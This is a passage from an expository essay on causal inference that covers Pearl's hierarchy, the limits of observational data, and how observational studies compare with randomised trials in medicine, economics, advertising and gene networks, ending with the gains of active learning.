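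Observation still narrows the possibilities. X and Y are both already active in 45% of cells, and switching X on in every cell would change nothing in those, so Y would be active in at least 45% of all cells. Nobody has seen what Y would do in the half of cells where X is off if X were switched on, so the total could be anything from 45% to 95%. By the same reasoning, switching X off in every cell would leave Y active in between 5% and 55% of them. Activating X might therefore raise the activity of Y by as much as 90 percentage points or lower it by as much as 10. Observing a billion more cells would give more precise estimates of these limits but would not narrow the range between them.

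Records can also make the worse treatment look better. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give the example of a clinic with two treatments, A and B. Of its 100 patients, the youngest 30 would recover on either treatment, the next 10 only on A, and the oldest 60 on neither. Doctors give A to the oldest 20 and B to everyone else, so in the records nobody on A recovered and 37.5% of those on B did. But 40 patients would recover if everyone took A, and only 30 if everyone took B.

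### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions like these into three levels. Questions of association are about what one observation indicates about another, such as how often Y is active in cells where X is active. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone set X to a chosen value. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it. Scientists could answer all three with a complete structural causal model, but they rarely have one and must work backwards from data.

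In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved that the answers at one level almost never determine the answers at the next. They call this the causal hierarchy theorem, and say that the hierarchy almost never collapses. The intervention level would collapse into the association level if every model that fitted the observations gave the same answers about interventions, so that anyone with enough observations could calculate the effect of any action.

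"Almost never" here means that if a structural causal model is picked at random, with its probabilities drawn from a continuous range, the chance that its levels collapse is zero, just as a dart has zero chance of landing on one exact point of the board. There are still exceptions. For example, if a coin flip sets X and Y always matches X, experiments on the two variables settle every counterfactual about them.

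Observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention. For any causal model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another that matches every observation but gives a different result for some intervention. If the variables are correlated, the second model can be one in which a single hidden cause sets all of them. A lack of correlation doesn't rule out a causal effect either. In one of their examples, treatment and recovery are uncorrelated in the records, yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the quarter of patients whom the treatment would save are all among those who don't receive it.

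Observations alone can't distinguish between causal models that predict them equally well. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that neither more data nor more computing power removes this limit, so it would apply to a superintelligence too. Preferring the simpler model wouldn't help it decide whether X causes Y or Y causes X, because the two are equally simple.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much information observation can miss. Suppose there is a master switch, ten relays and ten lamps. The switch is on half the time, the relays follow it, and a lamp lights only if the switch and every relay wired to that lamp are on. Normally everything goes on and off together, whatever the wiring. There are 100 possible connections between relays and lamps, so about 10^30 wirings look identical to someone who only watches. Emadi proved that if all wirings are equally likely,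 an observer has at most a one in 10^30 chance of working out the effects of every intervention, however long they watch.

Ten experiments are enough to find the wiring. If someone holds the first relay off, the lamps wired to it stay dark while the others still light half the time. Holding off each relay in turn reveals all 100 connections. Each experiment has to run long enough to tell a lamp that never lights from one that happens to be dark. Emadi designed this system so that an observer would learn as little as possible from it, and most real systems vary more than this one.

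### Counterfactuals that experiments leave open

Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients who take a drug survive, and so do half of those who don't. The drug might do nothing, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of models like this to show that two models can predict the same results for every observation and experiment but give opposite answers about an individual. If a patient took the drug and died, the first model implies that the patient would have died anyway, and the second implies that the drug killed the patient.

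No trial can give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment, so a trial that finds no average effect on survival can't rule out that the drug saves some patients and kills as many others. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) discusses an assumption that would rule this out, which is that a cause never works in the opposite direction in anyone. If the drug never kills anyone, then finding no average effect means that it never saves anyone either.

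Scientists can also look for a measurable difference between patients. If a blood test could distinguish the patients the drug saves from those it kills, a trial within each group would show the two effects. The questions that experiments leave open therefore depend partly on what scientists know how to measure.

Experiments can measure some counterfactuals. One example, which Bareinboim (2024) discusses, is how patients who take a treatment would have done without it. A hospital could have each doctor record which treatment they would choose, then assign treatments by lottery and see how patients do when their doctor chose the drug but they didn't get it. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim investigate which other counterfactuals an experiment can sample directly. In a sequel, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), they work out what else can be inferred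 from such data, and find that for some counterfactuals it can give only upper and lower limits.

### Breaking the tie without an experiment

Scientists routinely infer causes from observation by adding assumptions about causes to the data. Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that the hierarchy theorem doesn't make this hopeless. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that such conclusions always need assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics. Each of the main methods relies on different assumptions.

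Patterns of conditional independence among three variables can reveal the direction of an effect. Suppose genes X and Y are each active in half the cells, independently of each other, and gene Z is active whenever at least one of them is. Among cells where Z is active, Y is active two-thirds of the time, but among those where X is inactive, Y is always active. When two variables are unrelated overall but become related once a third is known, this is a sign that both cause the third.

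Passive observation can't distinguish some causal arrangements of three genes, X, Y and Z. X might activate Z, which activates Y, or the chain might run from Y through Z to X, or Z might activate both. In each case X and Y are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cells with the same value of Z. Researchers call a set of causal diagrams that can't be distinguished in this way an equivalence class. Three variables have 25 possible diagrams without feedback loops, and these fall into 11 classes. Diagrams in the same class can still imply different results when a scientist intervenes. Suppose the first gene in a chain is active in half the cells, and each later gene copies the previous one with a 10% error rate. Switching on X then makes Y active in 82% of cells if the chain starts at X, but leaves Y active in 50% if it starts at Y.

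This method usually assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that any independence between variables comes from how the diagram connects them, not from effects that happen to cancel out. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites a proof that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the effects vary smoothly. That is less reassuring in biology, because evolution did not set those strengths at random. For example, hot weather warms the body but also makes it sweat, which cools it, so body temperature barely changes. A method that relied on faithfulness could conclude that the weather has no effect on body temperature.

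Even when both assumptions hold, observations can leave much of the causal structure undecided. If ten variables are all directly connected to one another, there are no independences from which to infer the causal order. Emadi shows that all 3,628,800 possible orders then typically fit the observations.

Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and Y equals X plus a random error spread evenly between −1 and 1. The error in Y has the same range whatever the value of X. If we instead model X as Y plus an error, the range of that error depends on Y. When Y is 5, X can be anywhere from 4 to 6, but when Y is 10.9, X has to be between 9.9 and 10. So a model in which Y causes X with an independent error doesn't fit.

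LiNGAM, a method that Shohei Shimizu and colleagues published in 2006, uses this asymmetry for straight-line relationships. Co-author Patrik Hoyer and others later extended it to curved ones. Both versions assume that there are no hidden common causes, and that the errors are independent of the cause and add to the effect. For straight lines, the errors must also not follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, because if everything is Gaussian, the backwards model fits perfectly. Emadi notes that one way around this is to assume all the errors have the same variance. The method can't help with the two original genes, because a 10% copying error looks the same in both directions.

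**Adjustment for measured confounders.** Suppose a hospital treats 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones. It gives a drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Among the severe cases, 40 of the 80 treated patients survive, as do 8 of the 20 untreated ones. Among the mild cases, 19 of the 20 treated patients survive, as do 72 of the 80 untreated ones. The drug improves survival from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. But it looks harmful when the two groups are combined, because 59% of treated patients survive, compared with 80% of untreated ones.

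To estimate what would happen if everyone took the drug, average the results for each level of severity z, weighted by how common that level is among all the patients:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

This gives 72.5% survival with the drug and 65% without. The calculation assumes that severity is the only common cause of treatment and survival, or that the hospital has recorded all the others. Every group must also include both treated and untreated patients. In Park and Lee's clinic, recording everyone's age would not have been enough, because none of the 80 younger patients received treatment A.

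**Instruments and natural experiments.** An instrument is a source of variation, such as chance or an unrelated decision, that changes X for some people and not others. Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene more or less at random, so a genetic variant can serve as an instrument. Suppose people with a certain variant have cholesterol levels 10 points lower and a risk of heart attack one percentage point lower. Dividing the difference in risk by the difference in cholesterol suggests that each point of cholesterol adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. This estimate requires that the variant affects the heart only through cholesterol and shares no common cause with heart attacks. If the effect of cholesterol varies substantially between people, the estimate applies only to some of them.

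John Snow's comparison of London's water companies was a natural experiment. He assumed that the two companies' customers were alike in everything else that affects the risk of cholera.

A more powerful AI model doesn't remove the need for causal information beyond observational data. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes neural networks that can answer some questions about interventions from observational data, but only if someone first gives them information about the causal diagram.

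Data also can't always confirm the assumptions. Ibeling and Icard proved that if an assumption is strong enough to let people infer counterfactuals from experiments in general, it can't be statistically verified. This holds even when the order of events is known. But data can refute some assumptions. For example, if the errors depend on the supposed cause whichever variable is treated as the cause, LiNGAM's assumptions are wrong for that pair of variables.

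### How many experiments are enough

When assumptions are too doubtful, scientists can run experiments, and they may need surprisingly few. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) considered a researcher who wants the complete causal diagram of N variables and can randomise any of them.

Suppose an experiment randomises gene V but not gene W. If the two remain related whichever other genes the researcher takes into account, V directly causes W. If they don't, there are two possibilities left. Either W causes V, in which case randomising V has hidden the connection, or neither directly causes the other. Watching both genes without randomising either shows whether they are directly connected at all. So the researcher needs two tests for each pair, one that randomises exactly one of the genes and one that randomises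 neither. (Randomising each gene in a separate experiment also works.)

If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify the causal relations among N variables, or 15 experiments for 16 variables. If an experiment can randomise many variables independently at once, the number drops to log₂N + 1, or 5 for 16 variables.

Five experiments can be enough if the 16 genes are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary (0000 to 1111). The first experiment randomises the eight genes whose first digit is 1, the second randomises the eight whose second digit is 1, and the third and fourth do the same for the remaining digits. Any two genes differ in at least one digit, so for each of the 120 pairs, at least one of these experiments randomises one gene and not the other. Gene 1111 is randomised in all four, so the fifth experiment randomises nothing, to show how that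 gene behaves when left alone.

If each experiment can manipulate at most four genes, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives seven experiments. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Covering that many would take 19,999 experiments if each manipulated one gene, or 15 if each could manipulate any number.

Nobody could run those 15 experiments, since each would have to set thousands of genes at random in the same cell without killing it. The calculation also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that there is no feedback, which is common among genes, and that each experiment shows without error which variables are independent. For systems with hidden causes, Eberhardt and colleagues could only conjecture that N experiments would be enough if each randomized one variable, or 2 log₂N if each could randomize many at once. For 16 variables, that would be 16 or 8 experiments.

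The schedule of five experiments is fixed before the first one begins. Someone who received all the results in an envelope would learn as much about the diagram as the person who ran them. And for experiments on one variable at a time, Eberhardt and colleagues report that choosing each experiment in light of the earlier results doesn't reduce the number needed in the worst case. What the learner can't do without, in the worst case, is the interventions. (Choosing well can still save a lot in easier cases.)

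### Stopping once the models agree

A scientist rarely needs to know the whole causal diagram. If every model that fits the evidence predicts that a drug will work, it may not matter which model is right. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure based on this idea. The procedure keeps every candidate model that fits the observations and looks for an intervention for which two of them predict different results. It runs that intervention, discards the models that predicted wrongly, and repeats. It stops when the remaining models agree on every intervention below a chosen cost. If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining model will correctly predict the results of all those interventions, including the ones nobody ran.

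Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on neural networks that read images of three handwritten digits. One digit indicates whether to read the left or the right of the other two, and the network has to say whether that digit is at least 5. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green. Networks trained on up to 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But they had learned to rely on colour, so when the researchers edited a single digit, for example by recolouring it, the networks' answers differed from the correct answer based on shape 26% of the time.

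More images of the same kind could not have corrected this, because shape and colour indicated the same digit in all of them. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the error fell to 3%. That improvement came from records in which the two possible causes sometimes indicated different digits, and it required no experiment.

The procedure needed about 14 edits per image on average to establish how a network would respond to the other edits within the cost limit. Its guarantee held in all 1,728 runs where the true description of the network was among the candidates. The researchers also tested networks that bypassed an internal part every candidate assumed was in use. When the interventions included changes to that part and the cost limit was high enough, 97% of runs ended in a false guarantee. All the candidates agreed about what the part did, so the procedure never tested it. Twenty more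 interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these errors.

An oracle that suggests experiments could make the same mistake. If it suggests only tests for which its theories predict different results, it may never discover an error that all of them share. Its users would therefore benefit from running some experiments that it rates as uninformative.

### What this means for an oracle

The theorem implies that an oracle with only observational data and no assumptions about causes cannot work out the effect of every intervention. It might forecast perfectly which patients will return to hospital. It might also guess correctly what a new drug would do, but it could not tell from its data that the guess was better than a rival one. Even if it also received the results of every possible experiment on the variables it knows about, it would generally still be unable to answer some questions about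 individual cases.

The AI with the complete library is in a much better position, because the theorem applies equally to experiments a learner performed and experiments it read about. For the two genes, a paper on switching on X and another on switching on Y would settle the causal question, which no survey of cells could do. Accurate written reports can carry this information as well as raw data can. For an intervention that nobody has tried, the AI would need assumptions connecting it to interventions that people have tried.

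It would also do better wherever scientists already know the mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues give Newtonian physics as an example. An engineer can calculate what would happen to a bridge if a girder were removed, without removing it. Much of physics is like this, but much less of medicine is, so the theorem is a bigger obstacle to understanding Alzheimer's disease than to understanding bridges.

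Agents face the same limits, and acting doesn't always produce useful data. If a medical robot gave a drug mainly to patients who looked ill, but its log didn't record how they looked, anyone reading the log would be unable to separate the drug's effects from those of the illness, as with the doctors' records.

The theorem also concerns what data can determine without assumptions. It doesn't show how often careful researchers go wrong when they rely on plausible assumptions, which we can learn only by comparing their conclusions with the results of trials.

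## How often observational studies agree with experiments

Researchers have compared observational studies with experiments in medicine, economics, advertising and cell biology. Some observational studies came very close to the experimental result, and others got the direction of the effect wrong.

### Imitating drug trials with insurance records

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance records. The researchers chose trials that looked possible to imitate because the records showed the drug, the outcome and the main confounders. For each trial, they found insured patients who met its entry criteria and had just started one of the drugs. They paired patients on different drugs who had nearly the same propensity score, which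 is the estimated probability of receiving a treatment given a patient's recorded characteristics. They considered more than 100 characteristics and registered the plan for each study before looking at how the drugs affected patients.

| | All 32 trials | 16 close imitations | 16 looser imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Insurance estimate within the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
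| Full or partial agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |

An exact repeat of a trial would miss the first trial's confidence interval about one time in six by chance, so the close imitations did about as well as a second trial would have. But Wang and Schneeweiss decided how to divide the trials after the fact, which could make the close group look better than it should. They also picked all 32 trials because they were feasible to imitate, so these figures are closer to a best case than to an average.

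Adjusting for patients' characteristics made a large difference. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the drug reduced the rate of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths by 13%. A raw comparison of insured patients suggested a 43% reduction, and matching patients on their characteristics brought this down to 18%. Matching didn't always bring the results this close to the trial's. A heart-failure drug reduced the rate of bad outcomes by 20% in the trial PARADIGM-HF but had no apparent benefit in the insurance records. In IMPACT, a trial of a three-drug inhaler for chronic lung disease, flare-ups were 15% less common with the inhaler, but in the records they were 13% more common.

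Some of these gaps exist because the two studies measured different things. Slides from Duke-Margolis' *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) note that 38% of the patients in an inhaler trial were already on triple therapy before it began. Those assigned to two drugs had to give one up, so the trial partly measured the harm of stopping a treatment. Doctors seldom stop a treatment that is working, so the insurance records contained little evidence about that harm. *Design differences explain variation in results*, a follow-up analysis, examines how much of the disagreement such mismatches explain.

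Individual observational studies are less reliable when they aren't designed to copy a trial. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* pooled 29 reviews of drug research and found little difference, on average, between observational studies and trials. However, it classed the difference as extreme in 43% of comparisons.

### Hormone therapy and smoking

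Hormone therapy after the menopause is the best-known case in which observational studies and an experiment disagreed. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed tens of thousands of American nurses, women who took hormones had roughly 40% less coronary heart disease than women who didn't, even after researchers adjusted for smoking, weight and other risks. Many doctors came to prescribe hormones partly to protect the heart. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormones or a placebo. The trial ended early, in 2002, and by then the hormone group had 29% more coronary heart disease than the placebo group.

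The usual explanation is that women who chose hormones were already healthier and wealthier. Suppose a hidden factor triples the risk of heart disease, and half of the women who don't take hormones have this factor, but only a tenth of those who do. Compared with women who lack the factor, the average risk is then 2 times as high among women who don't take hormones and 1.2 times as high among those who do. Hormones would seem to cut the risk by 40% even if they had no effect.

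Confounding may not be the main reason, though. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records as if they came from a trial, following each woman from the time she started hormones. The earlier analyses had compared current users with non-users, which gave too little weight to women who fell ill soon after starting. In the new analysis, women who started hormones had 42% more heart disease than other women in the first two years, though this figure was imprecise, and about the same amount over the whole period. The women in the trial had also typically started hormones much longer after the menopause than the nurses had. A better analysis of the nurses' records could therefore have found much of the right answer before the trial.

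Scientists are as sure that smoking causes lung cancer as they are of almost anything in medicine, and most of the evidence in humans is observational. Nobody has run the decisive trial, because it would mean assigning people to smoke for decades. Trials of programmes that help people quit have been too small to measure the effect on lung cancer precisely.

In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959. They showed that if smoking didn't cause lung cancer but smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers, a gene that explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Among the British doctors whom Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed in the 1950s, the heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at about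 24 times the rate of non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers had the gene, 120% of the heaviest smokers would need to have it to explain that difference, which is impossible.

A rarer gene could pass this test only if it raised the risk at least 24-fold. It would also have to be more common among people who smoked more, and become less dangerous when people quit, since the risk fell among doctors who gave up. Even then, it couldn't explain why lung cancer became common a few decades after cigarettes did. The inference was sound because the effect was very large and researchers could check what else the rival explanation implied. An apparent 40% reduction in heart disease, by contrast, is small enough that an ordinary difference between two groups of women could produce it.

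### A job-training programme

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested his field's methods on a question that an experiment had already answered. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes the study and reanalyses its data. In the experiment, an American programme offered up to a year of training to a random selection of eligible people with very poor job prospects. The programme raised the 1978 earnings of the men in LaLonde's sample by about $886.

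LaLonde then replaced the experiment's control group with men from two national surveys. In 1975 those men had earned an average of about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. He applied the standard statistical adjustments, and many of them implied that the training had greatly reduced the trainees' earnings.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got much better results with propensity scores. They used a subset of the men, those with two years of earlier earnings on record, for whom the experimental gain was $1,794. Imbens and Xu reran this analysis with a range of modern methods. With one survey, the raw difference in earnings was minus $8,497, but several methods gave estimates close to $1,794. With the other survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. On LaLonde's original sample, most estimates were still negative.

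Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which applies the same method to an outcome that the treatment can't have affected. They used earnings in 1975, before the training began, so the true effect was zero, but every method estimated a large negative effect. The methods that came close to the experimental result for 1978 had therefore probably not made the two groups comparable, and their success may have been partly luck. These methods were also much worse at showing whom the training helped. Their estimates for different kinds of trainee ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, compared with a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817 in the experiment.

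### Facebook advertisements

LaLonde knew only a few facts about each man, so richer data might solve the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used some of the richest data available, from 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook. They tried to recover the experiments' results without the control groups, by comparing people who had seen an advertisement with people who were eligible to see it but hadn't, using more than 5,000 recorded features of each user.

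They tried propensity scores and a newer method, double machine learning. Double machine learning predicts both who will see the advertisement and who will respond, then looks for a link between the errors in the two predictions. Neural networks made the predictions for both methods. The table gives the median increase in each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
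|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method still overstated the effect on final steps nearly fivefold. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), an earlier study of 15 experiments, found that observational estimates were off by a factor of three in half the cases.

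Facebook holds an auction for each advertising space, and the winner depends partly on how likely the user is to respond. People who see an advertisement for shoes were therefore often about to buy shoes already. The auction uses constantly changing details that the company doesn't normally keep. Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". A much more intelligent analyst with the same 5,000 features would still lack the information that determined who saw which advertisement.

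### Gene networks

In cell biology, researchers can test whether methods do better when given interventional data. With a technique related to CRISPR gene editing, biologists can turn down one gene in a cell and measure the activity of thousands of others. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used two datasets of about 160,000 cells each. Biologists had turned down 622 different genes across one dataset and 383 across the other, and left about 11,000 cells in each untouched.

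Each method had to list which genes affect which others. Some methods received only the untouched cells, and others received the altered cells too. Chevalley and colleagues then checked the lists against cells they had held back. If a list includes an effect of gene A on gene B, turning down A should change B's activity.

Interventions help a great deal in theory and in simulated data. On the real cells, though, methods that used them did no better overall than methods that used only observational data. GIES, which extends the observational method GES to use interventions, didn't outperform GES on either dataset. On one dataset, GIES did worse as more of the genes were turned down.

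Interventional data don't help much if a method's assumptions prevent it from using them. Suppose A activates B, and B suppresses A. Experiments on the two genes would show both effects, but GIES assumes there are no feedback loops, so it can't include both in its output. Many methods also couldn't handle hundreds of genes at once, so the researchers split the genes into small groups and ran each method on one group at a time. A gene in one group could then be a hidden common cause of two genes in another, which many of these methods assume never happens.

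Chevalley and colleagues then held a contest for methods that make better use of interventions, and *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes several entries. BetterBoost gives priority to gene pairs in which turning down the first gene clearly changes the activity of the second, and relies on ordinary prediction where nobody has turned down the first gene. Mean Difference does little more than subtract the second gene's average activity in untouched cells from its average when the first gene is turned down.

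These simple methods did much better. *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025) reports that contest entries topped the ranking, even with only a quarter of the interventions. Four of them, including BetterBoost and Mean Difference, improved a lot when given more interventions. The scoring favours this approach because it measures how much gene B changes when gene A is turned down, which is almost exactly what Mean Difference calculates. The scoring also doesn't distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through a third gene. But Mean Difference, unlike BetterBoost, also did well against databases of known interactions.

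Sprengel and Velten (2026) tested methods for inferring gene networks in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*. In clean simulations of ten genes, two of the more sophisticated methods scored 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1, ahead of the simpler Mean Difference at 0.80 and a method that ignores interventions at 0.53. But with 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference did best. On real melanoma cells with 221 altered genes, no two methods produced networks that overlapped by more than 5%, so most of the networks must have been largely wrong.

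Researchers have also tried using AI to predict the effects of experiments that nobody has run. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* found that adding such predictions to real data made the contest methods miss fewer interactions. But Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, tested four other models and concluded that the models' predictions exaggerate effects and make the true network harder to recover.

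### Knowing in advance which answers to trust

A better reasoner could have foreseen several of these failures. Anyone who understood Facebook's auction would expect the advertisements to look more effective than they were. LaLonde ran a placebo test on earlier earnings, and many of his estimates failed it. In the 1980s Diana Petitti and colleagues found that women who took oestrogen were also less likely to die from accidents, murder and suicide, which oestrogen presumably doesn't prevent.

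In RCT-DUPLICATE, Wang and Schneeweiss expected difficulty reproducing three diabetes trials from insurance records. No patient in the records takes a placebo, so they compared patients on the newer drugs with patients on a much cheaper drug, who were probably poorer in ways the records don't show. The trials found almost no effect on the heart, with changes in risk of +2%, −2% and 0%. The records showed reductions of 10%, 11% and 19%, and greater wealth among the patients on the newer drugs would bias the results in that direction.

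Observational studies are most likely to agree with experiments when researchers know why some people got the treatment and others didn't, and have recorded those reasons. It also helps if similar people exist in both groups and if the observational study measures the same thing as the trial. Imbens and Xu describe a study of lottery winners that passed its placebo tests easily. Chance had largely determined the prizes, and the researchers had data on six years of earnings before the win.

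But these signs are not fully reliable. Wang and Schneeweiss checked most of their studies against outcomes for which they already knew roughly what to expect, such as a drug's known side effects. Six checks failed, but five of the studies that failed them agreed well with their trials. Four of the five studies whose results differed most from their trials had passed. One of the 16 close imitations copied a large trial of blood-pressure drugs and showed a 17% benefit, but the trial itself found none.

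Wang and Schneeweiss also predicted the results of two trials before they came out, and both predictions agreed with the trials. For a diabetes drug, they predicted a 9% reduction in risk and the trial found 2%. For a prostate cancer drug, they predicted a 35% increase and the trial found 28%. The second agreement is weak evidence because the trial's result was consistent with anything from a 41% reduction to a 179% increase.

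Knowing that an estimate is wrong also isn't enough to work out the right one. A sceptic could have guessed that Facebook's advertisements increased purchases by less than 24%, but not that the figure was 5%. Getting closer requires knowing how wrong such estimates usually are, which past experiments can show. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) trained a model on 2,226 advertising experiments to predict an advertisement's effect from features of the campaign, including measures that would be badly biased on their own. On campaigns it hadn't seen, the model accounted for 88% of the variation in extra responses per dollar.

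The AI with the complete library could learn in the same way, without running any experiments, by comparing thousands of trials with observational studies of the same treatments. It would have many comparisons for drugs but far fewer for most other subjects. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, found 106 pairs of trials and observational studies designed to imitate them, and 99 of the pairs tested drugs. Where almost nobody has run trials, the AI would most need observational studies but would have little evidence about how far to trust them.

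## How much a learner gains by choosing its own data

When trials are scarce, a learner has to get as much as it can from each one, and how much it gets may depend on whether it can choose the tests. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the lowest concentration of an antibiotic that stops a bacterium from growing. The answer lies between 0 and 1 milligram per litre, and the laboratory needs it to within 0.001. All the data are interventional, because in every test somebody sets the concentration and sees whether the bacteria grow. Only the method of choosing the concentrations can differ.

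If the laboratory picks the amounts to test at random, it needs about a thousand tests for the nearest one on each side of the true value to be about 0.001 milligrams away on average. If it starts at 0.5 and uses each result to halve the remaining range, ten tests narrow the range to 1/1,024 of a milligram. In general, finding a threshold to within ε takes roughly 1/ε random tests but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. The answer for one example, here "growth" or "no growth", is called a label. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a problem that needs a million labels if the examples are picked at random, but only about 20 if the learner chooses them.

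Nearly all of this saving comes from using earlier results to choose later tests. A laboratory that fixed its whole plan in advance would still need about 500 tests, even if it spaced them evenly. It could instead run ten evenly spaced tests at a time. Each round would divide the remaining range into 11 parts, so three rounds would narrow it to 1/1,331 of its original width. That takes 30 tests instead of ten, but if each round lasts a day, it takes three days instead of ten.

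Needing fewer labels helps only if labels are hard to get. A chemist may have a list of a million molecules and not know which ones bind to a protein until somebody tests them. In a library of finished experiments the labels are already there, so choosing which papers to read saves time but adds no information.

### When choosing saves little

Halving works because each answer shows which half to search next. Suppose instead that a protein forms crystals only within a narrow band of acidity, and the band covers a thousandth of the possible range. A failed test then rules out one spot but doesn't show where to look next. A learner that works through a thousand slots in order will need about 500 tests on average and 1,000 at worst, while one that tests at random will need about 1,000 on average. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows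 that the worst case stays this bad even when the learner can test any point.

After one success, ten halvings are enough to find each edge of the band. If the band covers a tenth of the range, about ten random tests will hit it and about 20 more will locate both edges. Finding the first success is the slow part, and a later researcher could skip it if a single success had been published.

Dasgupta describes the disagreement coefficient, which measures how bad this slow part can be. It applies to a cautious learner that requests a label only when the explanations it hasn't yet ruled out disagree about the answer. For any fraction r, D(r) is the share of cases on which at least two explanations disagree, counting only explanations that differ from the truth in at most a fraction r of cases. The coefficient θ is the largest value of D(r)/r.

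For a threshold, the explanations within r of the truth place it at most r too far left or right. They disagree only in a strip of width 2r, so θ is 2. For the crystals, an explanation that places a vanishingly thin band anywhere in the range is wrong in only about a thousandth of cases. Together, such explanations disagree about the whole range, so θ is at least 1,000. The cautious learner needs roughly θ × d × log(1/ε) labels, where d measures how flexible the set of explanations is (1 for thresholds, 2 for bands), while a passive learner needs roughly d/ε. The cautious learner loses its advantage when θ is as large as 1/ε.

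A learner that chooses its own data never has to do worse than a passive one. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) points out that such a learner can always request the labels a passive learner would have received and learn from them in the same way. This doesn't show that the gain from choosing is large, and neither does Gwern's proof about agents and tools.

The gain can also depend on whether the learner may invent new examples or only choose among existing ones. Suppose a thousand points lie on a circle inside a square, and an unknown straight line separates positive points from negative ones. The line may cut off just one point on the circle. A learner that can ask only about the thousand points may have to ask about all of them. If it can ask about any point in the square, it can start with the four corners. A line that cuts off anything inside the square must also cut off a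 corner, so the corners can't all have the same label. The learner can then use binary search along two edges to find where the line crosses them, which takes a few dozen questions in all.

A chemist who can make new compounds may learn much faster than one who can test only compounds that are already available. But Wang and Dughmi note that examples a learner invents can be unnatural or hard to interpret. A biologist may want a cell with a particular combination of active genes and find that no such cell survives.

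### Wrong answers and biased choices

Noise also reduces the advantage. If each antibiotic test is wrong 10% of the time, a single error early in the halving sends the rest of the search to the wrong place. Running every test five times and taking the majority result raises the total from 10 tests to 50, still far fewer than a thousand, and leaves about an 8% chance of a mistake somewhere if the errors are independent. Noise is harder to handle when errors cluster near the threshold, where bacteria may grow on one day and not on the next, because a learner that is doing well runs most of its tests there.

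Let ν be the error rate of the best available explanation, and suppose the learner wants to come within ε of it. Leaving out constants, Dasgupta gives these requirements:

Passive: d/ε + dν/ε²

Active: θ × (d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²)

If the best explanation is wrong 10% of the time and the learner wants to come within one percentage point of that, the terms that depend on noise are 1,000d for the passive learner and 100dθ for the active one. Choosing saves at most a factor of about ten, and a large θ could cancel even that. No method can remove the term ν²/ε² in general, but Hanneke has since proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that a better method can remove θ from the main term. Choice therefore helps with every set of explanations when there is noise, although once the noise dominates, the active learner still needs about ν times as much data as the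 passive one.

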